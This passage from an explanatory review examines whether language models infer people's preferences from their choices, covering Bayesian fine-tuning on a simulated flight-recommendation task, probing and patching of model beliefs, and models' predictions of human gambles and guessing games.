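*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) already includes suitable filler, in passages that sound like reasoning but contain nothing about the problem, with phrases such as "Let me think through this step by step."

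Another version could ask about people choosing which bag to throw away. Someone who throws away X and keeps A gives evidence of liking A more. A model that repeats the usual lesson would get the answer backwards, while one that compares what different people would do should get it right.

The filler condition would be the hardest to interpret. If filler helped, extra computation would be enough by itself, but computation could still matter even if filler didn't help. A language model may be able to use the extra steps only by writing down intermediate results, which for the candy choices would be the comparisons.

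## Repeated choices by one user: behaviour and internal representations

Each card in the 47-choice ranking task shows one choice by a stranger. An assistant that books someone's travel sees the same person choose many times, and its recommendations should improve as it sees more choices. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models improve in this way, using simulated users whose tastes never change.

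A session has five rounds. In each round, the model sees three flights, each with a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, and recommends one of them. The user then reveals which flight they wanted. The user's choices depend on four hidden weights, one for each feature, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A price weight of −1 means that the user strongly prefers cheap flights, and 0 means that price doesn't matter. Each feature is scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and a flight's utility is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The user always chooses the flight with the highest utility. Five possible weights for each of four features give 625 combinations, and excluding the one where every weight is 0 leaves 624 possible users.

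After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it the answers. Guessing would get 33% right. These users have true weights, whereas candy X has no true utility, so the score measures how often the model picks the flight the user would pick, rather than whether it agrees with human judges.

### One round of updating

The standard of comparison is a Bayesian assistant, an inverse decision-making model for choosers who always maximise utility. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. Because these users never make mistakes, each would make a given choice with probability 1 or 0 (apart from ties), so applying Bayes' rule means eliminating every user who would have chosen differently. The assistant then averages the remaining users' weights and recommends the flight with the highest utility under that average.

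Here is a smaller version with made-up flights. Suppose only price and duration matter, and the weights can only be −1, −0.5 or 0. That leaves eight possible users, with these utilities for three flights:

| Weights (price, duration) | Flight 1: price 0.1, duration 0.9 | Flight 2: price 0.5, duration 0.4 | Flight 3: price 0.9, duration 0.1 | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 | 2 |
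| −1, −0.5 | −0.55 | −0.70 | −0.95 | 1 |
| −1, 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.90 | 1 |
| −0.5, −1 | −0.95 | −0.65 | −0.55 | 3 |
| −0.5, −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5, 0 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.45 | 1 |
| 0, −1 | −0.90 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 3 |
| 0, −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 3 |

The user chooses Flight 1, which is cheap and slow. Only three of the eight possible users would have chosen it, so the probability of each of those three rises from 1/8 to 1/3. The average price weight goes from −0.56 to −0.83 and the average duration weight from −0.56 to −0.17. The assistant's estimate is now that the user cares a lot about price and little about duration.

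Suppose the next round offers flight A (price 0.3, duration 0.9) and flight B (price 0.6, duration 0.2). Before the first choice, the assistant would have recommended B. After it, the assistant recommends A, which has a utility of −0.40, compared with −0.53 for B. If the user takes B, the recommendation was wrong but still the best guess, since two of the three remaining users would have taken A. The choice of B leaves only the user with weights of −1 and −0.5.

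### Models and people without special training

Qiu and colleagues first tested eight language models that had no training on the task. These are the percentages of correct recommendations:

| | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
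| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most of the models learned little after the first round. Llama 3 70B is an exception, gaining 13 points compared with people's 8. Model size seems to matter. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on other tasks where evidence arrives over several turns, and also found that larger models combined the evidence better.

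More rounds did not solve the problem for Gemma 2 9B, one of the smallest models, which was still at 37% after 30 rounds instead of five. Qiu and colleagues also picked sets of flights for which the user's choice would reveal more about the weights. The Bayesian assistant became almost perfect with the most revealing sets, but Gemma did not improve. The 47-choice ranking task tests the ability to tell revealing choices from unrevealing ones, and GPT-4o did this well when it reasoned in writing.

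The human scores come from 720 people who played the assistant, 15 for each of 48 simulated users. They made their last recommendation after seeing only four choices, so the comparison is slightly unfair to them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people fall back on simple rules when they have little evidence, such as recommending the cheapest flight. Their example only partly supports this. For a user who wanted to leave early and didn't care about price, nine of the 15 people recommended the cheapest flight in one round, but only five did in another. Similar scores don't show that people and models make similar mistakes, and Qiu and colleagues leave that question open.

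Chain-of-thought prompting barely helped Gemma 2 9B, raising its accuracy from 37% to 39%, even though the prompt instructed it to estimate how probable each preference was and then use those estimates to choose. Similar instructions helped GPT-4o a great deal on the restaurant walks but did almost nothing for Llama-3-8B, so Gemma may have been too small to carry them out.

Reasoning models might do much better, and show the improvement with extra evidence that was missing from the flight task. In the button game, Guiomar and colleagues compared success in the shortest games, with 2 rounds of evidence, and the longest, with 15. Success rose by 40 percentage points for models using extended reasoning, about 11 for models with a short chain of thought, and about 3 for models that answered immediately.

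Gemma had trouble both working out what the user wanted and using that information to make recommendations. When Qiu and colleagues gave it the Bayesian assistant's conclusions about the user, still only 38% of its recommendations were correct. They also had Gemma rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5 and used an exact formula to turn its ratings into recommendations. Of these, 48% were correct, compared with 37% of the recommendations Gemma made itself, so Gemma had picked up something about the user that it failed to use.

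### Training on guesses and on true choices

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models, continuing each model's training so that it learned to reproduce an assistant's recommendations in 6,240 five-round sessions, ten for each simulated user. In one version, which they call oracle teaching, the assistant has the user's weights from the start and always recommends the flight the user goes on to choose. In the other, Bayesian teaching, the recommendations are the Bayesian assistant's guesses, many of which are wrong in the early rounds.

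The guesses taught the models more. These are the percentages of correct recommendations after round 5:

| | No training on the task | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

A model learns more from the Bayesian assistant's answers, which are sometimes wrong, than from the all-knowing assistant's correct ones, because the Bayesian assistant's answers depend only on information the model can also see. In the second round of the small example, the user has taken Flight 1 and must now choose between A and B. The Bayesian assistant recommends A, the better guess given what it has seen. If the user takes B, the all-knowing assistant recommends B, though nothing in the conversation so far explains why. In another session with the same conversation up to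 that point, it would recommend A. A model trained on the user's true choices therefore has to find the pattern behind answers that depend partly on hidden information.

In principle, enough true choices would teach the same thing, because the best way to predict an unknown choice is to use the probabilities from Bayes' rule. With limited examples, the guesses are a cleaner signal. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary by two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write that they expected a model that copies best guesses to learn to keep several possibilities open.

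Adding errors to the training data doesn't help by itself. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on the true choices again but replaced 40% of them with random wrong flights, about the Bayesian assistant's error rate, and Gemma reached only 45%. The assistant's prior matters less. Even when it was chosen to be the opposite of Gemma's own, training on the assistant's guesses brought Gemma to 66%, still better than training on true choices.

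The skill also carried over to other tasks. After Bayesian teaching on flights, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products. Training on true flight choices instead gave 53% on hotels and 61% on shopping.

### Four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker

A model could make the assistant's recommendations without internally tracking what the user wants. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, looked inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. By a belief they mean a set of probabilities for the user's weights. They set four requirements and gave these verdicts:

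| Requirement | Untrained | Trained on true choices | Trained on guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts like the Bayesian assistant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encodes the assistant's beliefs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acts on those beliefs | No | No | Partly |
| Turns them into a choice correctly | No | No | Partly |

Most of the work concerns Gemma 2 9B. The test of the first requirement was how often the model recommended the same flight as the Bayesian assistant, whether or not the user wanted that flight. The version trained on guesses did so 84% of the time and the version trained on true choices 69%, while the untrained version was near chance. Both trained versions gave about the same results when the earlier rounds came in a different order, as Bayes' rule requires.

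The choice-trained model's errors were also less sensible than the guess-trained model's. When the guess-trained model disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice. The choice-trained model, when it disagreed, gave them 48% and 26%.

### Reading beliefs with probes

Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes to test for encoded beliefs. Each layer of a language model turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers adjust the weights until the totals predict known values, in this case the probabilities that the Bayesian assistant gives to the user's possible preferences. If the probe also works on new conversations, the model's internal activity contains that information in a fairly simple form.

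The probes' error is 0 if they recover the assistant's probabilities exactly, and 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature, if all preferences are treated as equally likely. For beliefs after four observed choices, the error was 0.25 in the guess-trained model and 0.40 in the choice-trained model, but it stayed close to the equal-probability level in the untrained model. The information became readable between about layers 15 and 25 of Gemma's 42 layers.

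A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use. This may have happened here, because how accurately the probes recovered a belief in a given session did not predict how closely the model's choice probabilities matched the assistant's. A probe can also miss a belief that the model stores in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

### Changing the beliefs

If a model uses a belief, changing the belief should change its recommendation. Tsvilodub and colleagues collected 500 sessions in which the Bayesian assistant was most confident that the user wanted, for example, short flights, and averaged the model's internal activity over them. They then mixed this average into the model's activity in other sessions, a technique called patching. The patch covered eight layers and 33 consecutive tokens, starting where the user responds to the fourth recommendation.

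The researchers made the corresponding change to the Bayesian assistant's belief to see what should happen. The assistant changed its recommendation in 31% to 38% of sessions. The score gives equal weight to how often a model changes its recommendation when the assistant does and how often it keeps its recommendation when the assistant does, so a model that never changes gets 0.5.

The guess-trained model scored 0.77. Patching in random numbers of the same overall size barely changed its answers, so disturbance alone did not explain the effect of patching. When patching failed, the model had usually kept its old recommendation rather than switched to the wrong flight. Patching the last layers had no effect, although probes could still decode the belief there, so the model does not necessarily use information that probes can decode.

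The choice-trained model scored 0.52 (0.54 in an appendix table), which suggests that it makes little use of the belief that the probes found. But Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the patch's layers and strength to suit the guess-trained model, and other settings might have worked better on the choice-trained one.

### Swapping beliefs between models

The guess-trained model might do better because its beliefs are more accurate, because it uses them better, or both. To separate these explanations, Tsvilodub and colleagues patched the average activity from one model into the other. Patching in the guess-trained model's beliefs raised the choice-trained model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the reverse patch lowered the guess-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61.

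So better beliefs help, but they don't bring the choice-trained model up to 0.77. It may be worse at using beliefs. Another possibility is that the two models encode beliefs a little differently, so that each can read only part of what comes from the other. Tsvilodub and colleagues' next test avoids this problem because nothing passes between the models. They read each model's beliefs with probes and used the Bayesian assistant's exact formula to turn them into recommendations:

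| Gemma 2 9B | Agreement with the assistant, own recommendations | Agreement, decoded beliefs and exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on guesses | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Trained on true choices | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Applying the formula to the guess-trained model's decoded beliefs hardly improves on the model itself, which already uses those beliefs nearly as well as the formula can. Most of its remaining disagreement with the assistant therefore seems to come from the beliefs, or from the probes' imperfect reading of them. The choice-trained model gains 0.09 from the formula, so it encodes information about the user that it doesn't fully use. Untrained Gemma had a similar problem, since its ratings of the user predicted more than its recommendations did.

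The verdicts of only "partly" for the guess-trained model are justified, because patching changed many but not all recommendations, and it worked only when it covered several layers and many tokens. The exact formula also operates outside the model, so it can't show how the model gets from a belief to a choice.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also investigated how the model combines the five rounds. It could update a belief after each choice, or go back to all the earlier choices when making a recommendation. They blocked some of the information flow inside the model so that only one of these routes remained. Agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model could only update step by step, and to 0.68 when it could only combine everything at the end. The second route seems closer to what the model does, but neither fully describes it.

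The results for Llama 3 8B are similar to Gemma's, but patching had a weaker effect. For Qwen 2.5 7B, patching the model's beliefs had almost no effect, and the exact formula helped its two trained versions about equally, by 0.07 and 0.06. The evidence for Qwen therefore supports only the first two requirements, although Tsvilodub and colleagues write that the overall pattern holds for all three models. All three are small models trained specifically for this task, so we can't conclude from these findings what happens inside a large model that infers preferences without such training.

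### Users who make mistakes

A simulated user who never errs is easy to learn from but unrealistic. If a user errs even once, the Bayesian assistant permanently rules out their true weights, because it gives errors zero probability. Under the logit choice rule, an error would only make the true weights less likely. When Qiu and colleagues had simulated users choose a worse flight between 10% and 60% of the time, Gemma trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses predicted their preferences better than the Bayesian assistant did.

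They also recruited 500 people to act as users. Each rated their own preferences and then chose a flight in each of five rounds. Only about 60% of the choices matched the ratings. Untrained models did surprisingly well with these users from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Most people want cheap flights, so a model can do well by assuming that everyone does. When the researchers scored the models against people's ratings instead of their choices, untrained Gemma started out ahead but got worse as it saw more choices. Guess-trained Gemma did best overall.

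More encouraging evidence comes from a newer model and a simpler kind of choice. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then describe their preferences in writing. Claude Opus 4.5, with extended thinking on, predicted 74% of each person's choices in 13 new pairs from that person's earlier choices, and 71% from the written description. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy it reached with the description. GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

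A predictor could get some of that 74% right without knowing anything about the person, because two of the 13 new pairs were easy questions, such as those where one lottery is better in every respect. The other pairs closely resembled ones the person had already answered. Lottery choices also depend largely on how much risk someone will accept, whereas a choice of flight can reflect four separate preferences. Two choices may therefore reveal more about a gambler than about a traveller.

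## Evidence from the reverse task: predicting what people will choose

Inferring a preference from a choice requires an assumption about how people choose. Suppose someone takes $5 for certain over an even chance of winning $12. The gamble pays $6 on average, so an observer who expects people to take whatever pays most on average has to explain the choice by something unusual about this person, such as a strong dislike of risk. An observer who knows that many people would take the $5 learns much less about this person. Asking observers to predict choices shows more directly which assumption they make.

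Liu and colleagues gave this task to the same five models that had judged the candy and shock choices.

### Two gambling machines

The gambles came from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each, and the dataset records the share of answers for each gamble. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of the problems, excluding those with hidden probabilities or no feedback.

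*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its data with a choice between $27 for certain and a gamble that pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10%. The gamble's expected value, or average payoff, is the sum of each payoff times its probability, which is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 92 = $31.70. Someone who always maximises expected value would therefore take the gamble. But nine times out of ten it pays $2 less than the certain option, and some people would rather have the $27.

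In the main experiment, each model had to say which machine a person would choose. These are the correlations of its predictions with people's actual choices and with the rule of always taking the higher expected value:

| Model | People, zero-shot | People, chain-of-thought | Expected value, zero-shot | Expected value, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
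| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 0.58 | not run | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. Chain-of-thought prompting moved every model's predictions a little closer to people's choices and much closer to expected value. For GPT-4o, the correlation with people's choices rose by 0.14 and the correlation with expected value rose by 0.66.

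Because GPT-4o gave one all-or-nothing answer per problem, its correlations can be converted to rates of agreement. It predicted that the person would choose the machine with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems with written reasoning and about 64% without. The equivalent rate for people is about 74%, but this seems to count the majority's choice in each problem as everyone's choice, because the published correlation of 0.48 and squared error of 0.258 are consistent only if every human answer is 0 or 1. The correlations between models and people instead use the actual share of people who chose each machine. The correlation of 0.61 between GPT-4o and people is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.48 between people and the expected value rule, and doesn't show that GPT-4o predicts people better than the rule would.

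The zero-shot predictions were poor in a different way. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's zero-shot answers, and the best fit was a mixture in which most answers treated probabilities roughly as a rational chooser would and a minority ignored them. Counting both payoffs equally makes the gamble above seem worth $58.50 instead of $31.70, so taking the $27 looks absurd.

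### How correlation and error can both rise

For GPT-4 Turbo, chain-of-thought prompting improved the correlation with people from 0.60 to 0.64 but worsened the mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160.

An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Share of people who chose machine A | Cautious prediction | All-or-nothing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 0% |
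| 20% | 40% | 0% |

The cautious predictor gets the majority wrong in the two middle problems, but it is never more than 20 percentage points off. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.45 with people's choices and a squared error of 0.04. The all-or-nothing predictor gets every majority right, which gives a correlation of 0.89, but it is 40 points off in the middle problems, so its squared error is 0.10.

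GPT-4 Turbo's predictions similarly changed from shares such as 70% under the zero-shot prompt to either 0% or 100% under the chain-of-thought prompt. Liu and colleagues ran the zero-shot prompt 15 to 33 times per problem, once for each person who had answered it, and averaged the answers. They ran the chain-of-thought prompt only once because its answers never varied in a check on 1,000 problems. GPT-4o gave a single answer under both prompts, and with chain-of-thought its squared error fell from 0.199 to 0.164 and its correlation rose. GPT-4 Turbo's higher error therefore probably reflects the loss of averaging more than worse judgment about which machine people prefer.

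Still, predicting that everyone will make the same choice is a mistake when people are divided. The published figures imply that always answering 50% would give a squared error of about 0.05, lower than any of the models achieved. Asking for percentages directly didn't solve the problem. With written reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's percentages had a squared error of 0.120, so a typical prediction was about 35 points off, and the percentages still correlated at 0.85 with expected value.

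### Predicting a monkey

Liu and colleagues also varied how they described the chooser to GPT-4o. Specifying the person's age and whether they were a man or a woman made almost no difference to its predictions. With chain-of-thought prompting, the predictions for the six human profiles correlated with people's choices at 0.53 to 0.55 and with expected value at 0.96 to 0.97.

When they replaced the person with a monkey, the correlation with expected value fell to 0.87, and the correlation with people's choices rose to 0.63. GPT-4o was better at predicting people when it was asked about a monkey. (The 0.63 should be compared with the other profiles and not with the 0.61 in the main results, because the published p-values imply that these runs covered only about 1,000 problems.)

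Random errors alone wouldn't have had this effect, because enough of them to lower the correlation with expected value from 0.97 to 0.87 would also have lowered the correlation with people's choices, from 0.55 to about 0.49. The predictions for the monkey must therefore have departed from expected value in some of the same cases as people's choices do. GPT-4o could evidently make predictions closer to people's choices than the ones it made when the prompt said "person". The monkey predictions were the closer match only when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, they matched people's choices slightly less well than the predictions for human profiles did.

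### Did the prompt ask for expected value?

Liu and colleagues' prompt described someone choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that applies this wording literally should predict that the person will choose the machine with the higher expected value, regardless of what it would predict without the phrase. None of the published variations removes the phrase while keeping a human chooser, so the results don't show how much of the effect the phrase causes.

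The payment rule in the prompt is also a problem, because the chooser receives 10% of any winnings as a bonus but pays nothing for a loss. Suppose one machine has an even chance of winning or losing $20 and the other pays $1 for certain. The second has the higher expected value, $1 against $0. But the first gives an average bonus of $1 and the second a bonus of 10 cents, so someone who wants the most money should choose the first. Where losses are possible, some of people's departures from expected value may therefore have been sensible.

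### How well people predict each other

Another limitation, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they collected no predictions from people. Their experiment shows that the models expected too much rationality, but not whether people would have predicted any better.

People make a similar mistake when they predict others' risky choices, as Faro and Rottenstreich (2006) found in four studies reported in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk*. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of such choices, describes a fourfold pattern. People tend to seek risk when a gain is unlikely, as with lottery tickets, and avoid it when a gain is likely. They tend to avoid risk when a loss is unlikely, as with insurance, and seek it when a loss is likely. Participants predicted this pattern in others but underestimated its strength. For instance,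 if 70% of people would take a particular gamble over its expected value in cash, a typical prediction might be 60%. Faro and Rottenstreich attribute the error partly to an empathy gap, in which people struggle to imagine the full strength of the feelings that influence others' risky choices.

Participants in Hsee and Weber (1997) predicted that others would seek more risk than they would themselves, for both gains and losses, even when accurate predictions earned money. Where people avoid risk, this agrees with Faro and Rottenstreich, because a prediction of more risk-taking is then closer to risk-neutral. Where people already seek risk, the two findings conflict. The bias disappeared when the other person was vivid instead of abstract. The "person" in Liu and colleagues' prompt was very abstract, and an age and a gender add little detail.

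People's predictions therefore err in the same general direction as the models', at least where people avoid risk. The models' error looks larger, because Faro and Rottenstreich's participants still expected others to depart from risk neutrality, whereas GPT-4o with written reasoning almost always predicted that people would choose the option with the higher expected value. But the studies used different gambles and asked different questions, so a proper comparison would need people's predictions for the choices13k problems.

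### What newer models choose for themselves

Most of the newer studies of gambles ask a model what it would choose instead of asking it to predict people's choices. For the older models, which question was asked hardly mattered. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o which machine it would choose, its answers after written reasoning correlated at 0.93 with expected value and 0.61 with people's choices, almost the same as the correlations for its predictions. Whether this holds for newer models is unknown, so their choices are only indirect evidence of what they would predict.

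*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices that 20 models made for themselves with those of 360 people who faced the same gambles. The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent that always maximises expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people.

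The conversational models were not much like people either. The closest match between people and any leading model was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Conversational models often changed their choice when the two options swapped places, or when the same gamble was described as a loss instead of a gain. People did this much less often, as did the reasoning models. A model that fails to maximise expected value is therefore not necessarily a better stand-in for a person.

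The correlation of 0.14 is specific to this experiment, which Ge and colleagues built from only three pairs of gambles. They suggest it is low because they picked gambles on which people depart most from maximising. On the much broader choices13k problems, the corresponding correlation was 0.48.

Comparing versions of the same open model gave some idea of the cause. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B belonged to the conversational group, while the version trained for mathematics belonged to the reasoning group and chose far more like the maximiser. (But most of the open reasoning models moved well away from maximising when they saw a list of past outcomes instead of stated probabilities.) Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. Liu and colleagues had suggested another possible cause: editors remove mistakes from books and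 articles before models learn from them. That might make people look more rational than they are, but it doesn't explain why two versions of one model differ.

Asking for an explanation had a less consistent effect. Most models moved closer to maximising when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for none, but a request for mathematical reasoning often moved them less. Ge and colleagues didn't control whether the explanation came before or after the choice, so their results don't isolate the effect of chain-of-thought prompting.

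*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also tested models' own choices, with thinking switched on or off. With thinking on, models passed more tests of whether their preferences were coherent, such as whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The small model Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, switched from the guaranteed amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher, and it showed little of the usual human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. It did this without being told to maximise money, which suggests that the instruction to do so in Liu and colleagues' prompt isn't the only reason for such results.

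Reasoning didn't remove every departure from neutrality. Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one, as people often do. When Tak and colleagues primed it with mild fear, it refused every gamble. As with the monkey, describing a different chooser changed the answers, but this time the change was too large, because fear makes people more cautious but not to that extent.

Newer models follow expected value closely as well. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models gambled when the alternative was a certain amount:

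| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |

When the two options were worth the same, the first three models usually chose the certain amount. They therefore seem mildly risk-averse, but this had little effect on their choices when one option was worth more.

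Gambles may be a special case because there is a textbook formula for them, while there is none for shopping. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. They added a cue before some of the questions, such as that the purchase was a small treat or just practical. Every model chose the premium version more often after cues that suggested pleasure than after practical ones, as people do.

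Sun and colleagues tested the theory that this happens in people because thinking of a purchase as a pleasure makes them care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. Reasoning didn't reliably weaken the effect of the cues and sometimes strengthened it. So the finding that reasoning brings choices closer to a rational standard may not extend beyond problems where that standard is easy to calculate.

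### Guessing what opponents will guess

Number-guessing games come closer to prediction, because a good guess depends on what the other players will do. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as half. If the fraction is half, a player who expects an average of 30 should guess about 15. If everyone repeats this reasoning indefinitely, all the guesses fall to 0. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play against opponents described as in 16 earlier experiments with people. Models other than Llama guessed lower numbers than the people had, so the researchers conclude that these models tend to overestimate their opponents' sophistication.

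A guess below people's average isn't necessarily a mistake, however. When undergraduates played for half the average, their mean guess was 27, so the winning number was about 13.5. A player who understood the undergraduates perfectly would have guessed about half of what they did. It is more informative to compare the models' mean guesses with the winning number:

| Opponents and fraction | People's mean | Winning number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
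|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Game theory conference audience, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

A guess below the winning number suggests that the model expected its opponents to guess lower than they did. Excluding Llama 3.1 8B, which guessed much higher than the other four models in all four games, ten of the 16 mean guesses are clearly too low, five are too high, and one is almost exactly right. All four models overestimated the conference audience, but three underestimated the first-year students. The evidence for overestimation is therefore weaker than the comparison with people's averages suggests.

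A guess is also an imperfect measure of a model's prediction of its opponents' choices. The prompt placed the model in the same group as its opponents, with the same skills and education, so it may have answered as a first-year student would. None of the models chose the best strategy for two players, where guessing 0 can never lose because the lower number always wins. A model that makes this mistake may also derive its other guesses incorrectly from its predictions.

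These figures come from a working paper on models from 2024. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the version published later in 2025 included Claude Sonnet 4 and reached the same conclusion, and that models often lost because they played "too smart".

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) points to a similar trend in judgments about games. Reasoning brought models' judgments closer to both people's judgments and game-theoretic answers. But OpenAI's GPT-5 matched game theory better than its predecessor, o3, and matched people less well. Getting GPT-5 to imitate a novice was also harder than getting o3 to play like an expert.

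### Newer predictions of real people

In a few recent studies, models do predict people's decisions in settings more complex than a choice between two gambles. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models predict what people would do after talking with an artificial agent. When people had announced a decision, showing the models the conversation made predictions more accurate for those who kept their word and less accurate for those who broke it, so overall accuracy barely changed. People also cooperated more with an agreeable agent than with an extraverted one, but the models predicted nearly the same behaviour with both. The models expected people to be more consistent than they were, although this kind of consistency is unrelated to expected value.

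Giving a model a person's earlier dialogue can also make its predictions much more accurate. In one problem from *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), 38 of 44 people chose to travel by car over public transport. The model predicted public transport for 31 people when it had only demographic information, and the car for all 44 when it also had each person's dialogue. The second set of predictions was much closer to what people chose, but it again missed the minority, here the six who chose public transport.

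More reasoning doesn't reliably improve predictions of what people will choose. *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports that turning on thinking in several Qwen models gave little or no consistent gain in simulating real users from their histories, and sometimes made the results worse. The written reasoning often gave generic justifications instead of describing what the particular user was thinking.

### Training on human decisions

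Training on human choices narrows the gap considerably, at least for gambles. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the share of people who choose each option in choices13k, holding back a tenth of the problems for testing. Two of the three methods they compared trained the model to give the percentages directly. The third used reinforcement learning. The model wrote out reasoning and a prediction 12 times for each problem, and each prediction received a higher reward the closer it was to the true share. If 71% of people chose B, a prediction of 60% received 0.89 out of 1.

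On the test problems, the mean squared errors were between 0.0144 and 0.0155, with no significant differences between the methods. A typical prediction was about 12 percentage points off, compared with about 35 for GPT-4 Turbo's percentages, though the problems were not exactly the same. The best specialised model of these gambles, which takes numbers as input instead of a description in words, had a mean squared error of 0.0113.

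The version that reasoned was no more accurate than the versions that didn't, so written reasoning wasn't necessary for good predictions, though it didn't prevent them either. After training, the model still calculated expected values but referred more often to psychological factors and biases. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained it on artificial choices that always maximised expected value, its reasoning changed to suit those choices. Whether step-by-step reasoning leads a model to predict that people will maximise expected value therefore depends at least partly on what training has rewarded.

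It is less clear how far such training carries over to other tasks. In Guiomar and colleagues' button game, the Centaur models, which are language models fine-tuned on data from psychological experiments, performed near chance and no better than comparable Llama models. Their strategy was also far from the human one. Zhu and colleagues tested their model only on new gambles of the same kind. They also trained it to predict how a group divides between two options, whereas inferring a preference requires working out what one person's choice reveals about them.

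## What agreement with people does and does not show

With written reasoning, GPT-4o ranks the candy choices almost as people do, with a correlation of 0.97. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4o works out what the chooser wants. The argument goes like this:

1. People rank the choices by modelling the chooser, which means asking what someone must like to have chosen that way.
2. GPT-4o's ranking matches people's.
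3. Therefore GPT-4o also models the chooser's preferences.

Both premises need qualifying, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if both were true without qualification.

### Do people model the chooser?

The evidence that people infer preferences by modeling the chooser is good for candies but weaker for shocks, because a single surface cue fitted 21 of the 39 people better than the absolute utility criterion did. If many people just counted the shocks that the chooser turned down, a language model could match them by counting too, and GPT-4o's agreement with people (0.87) would not be evidence that it models the chooser.

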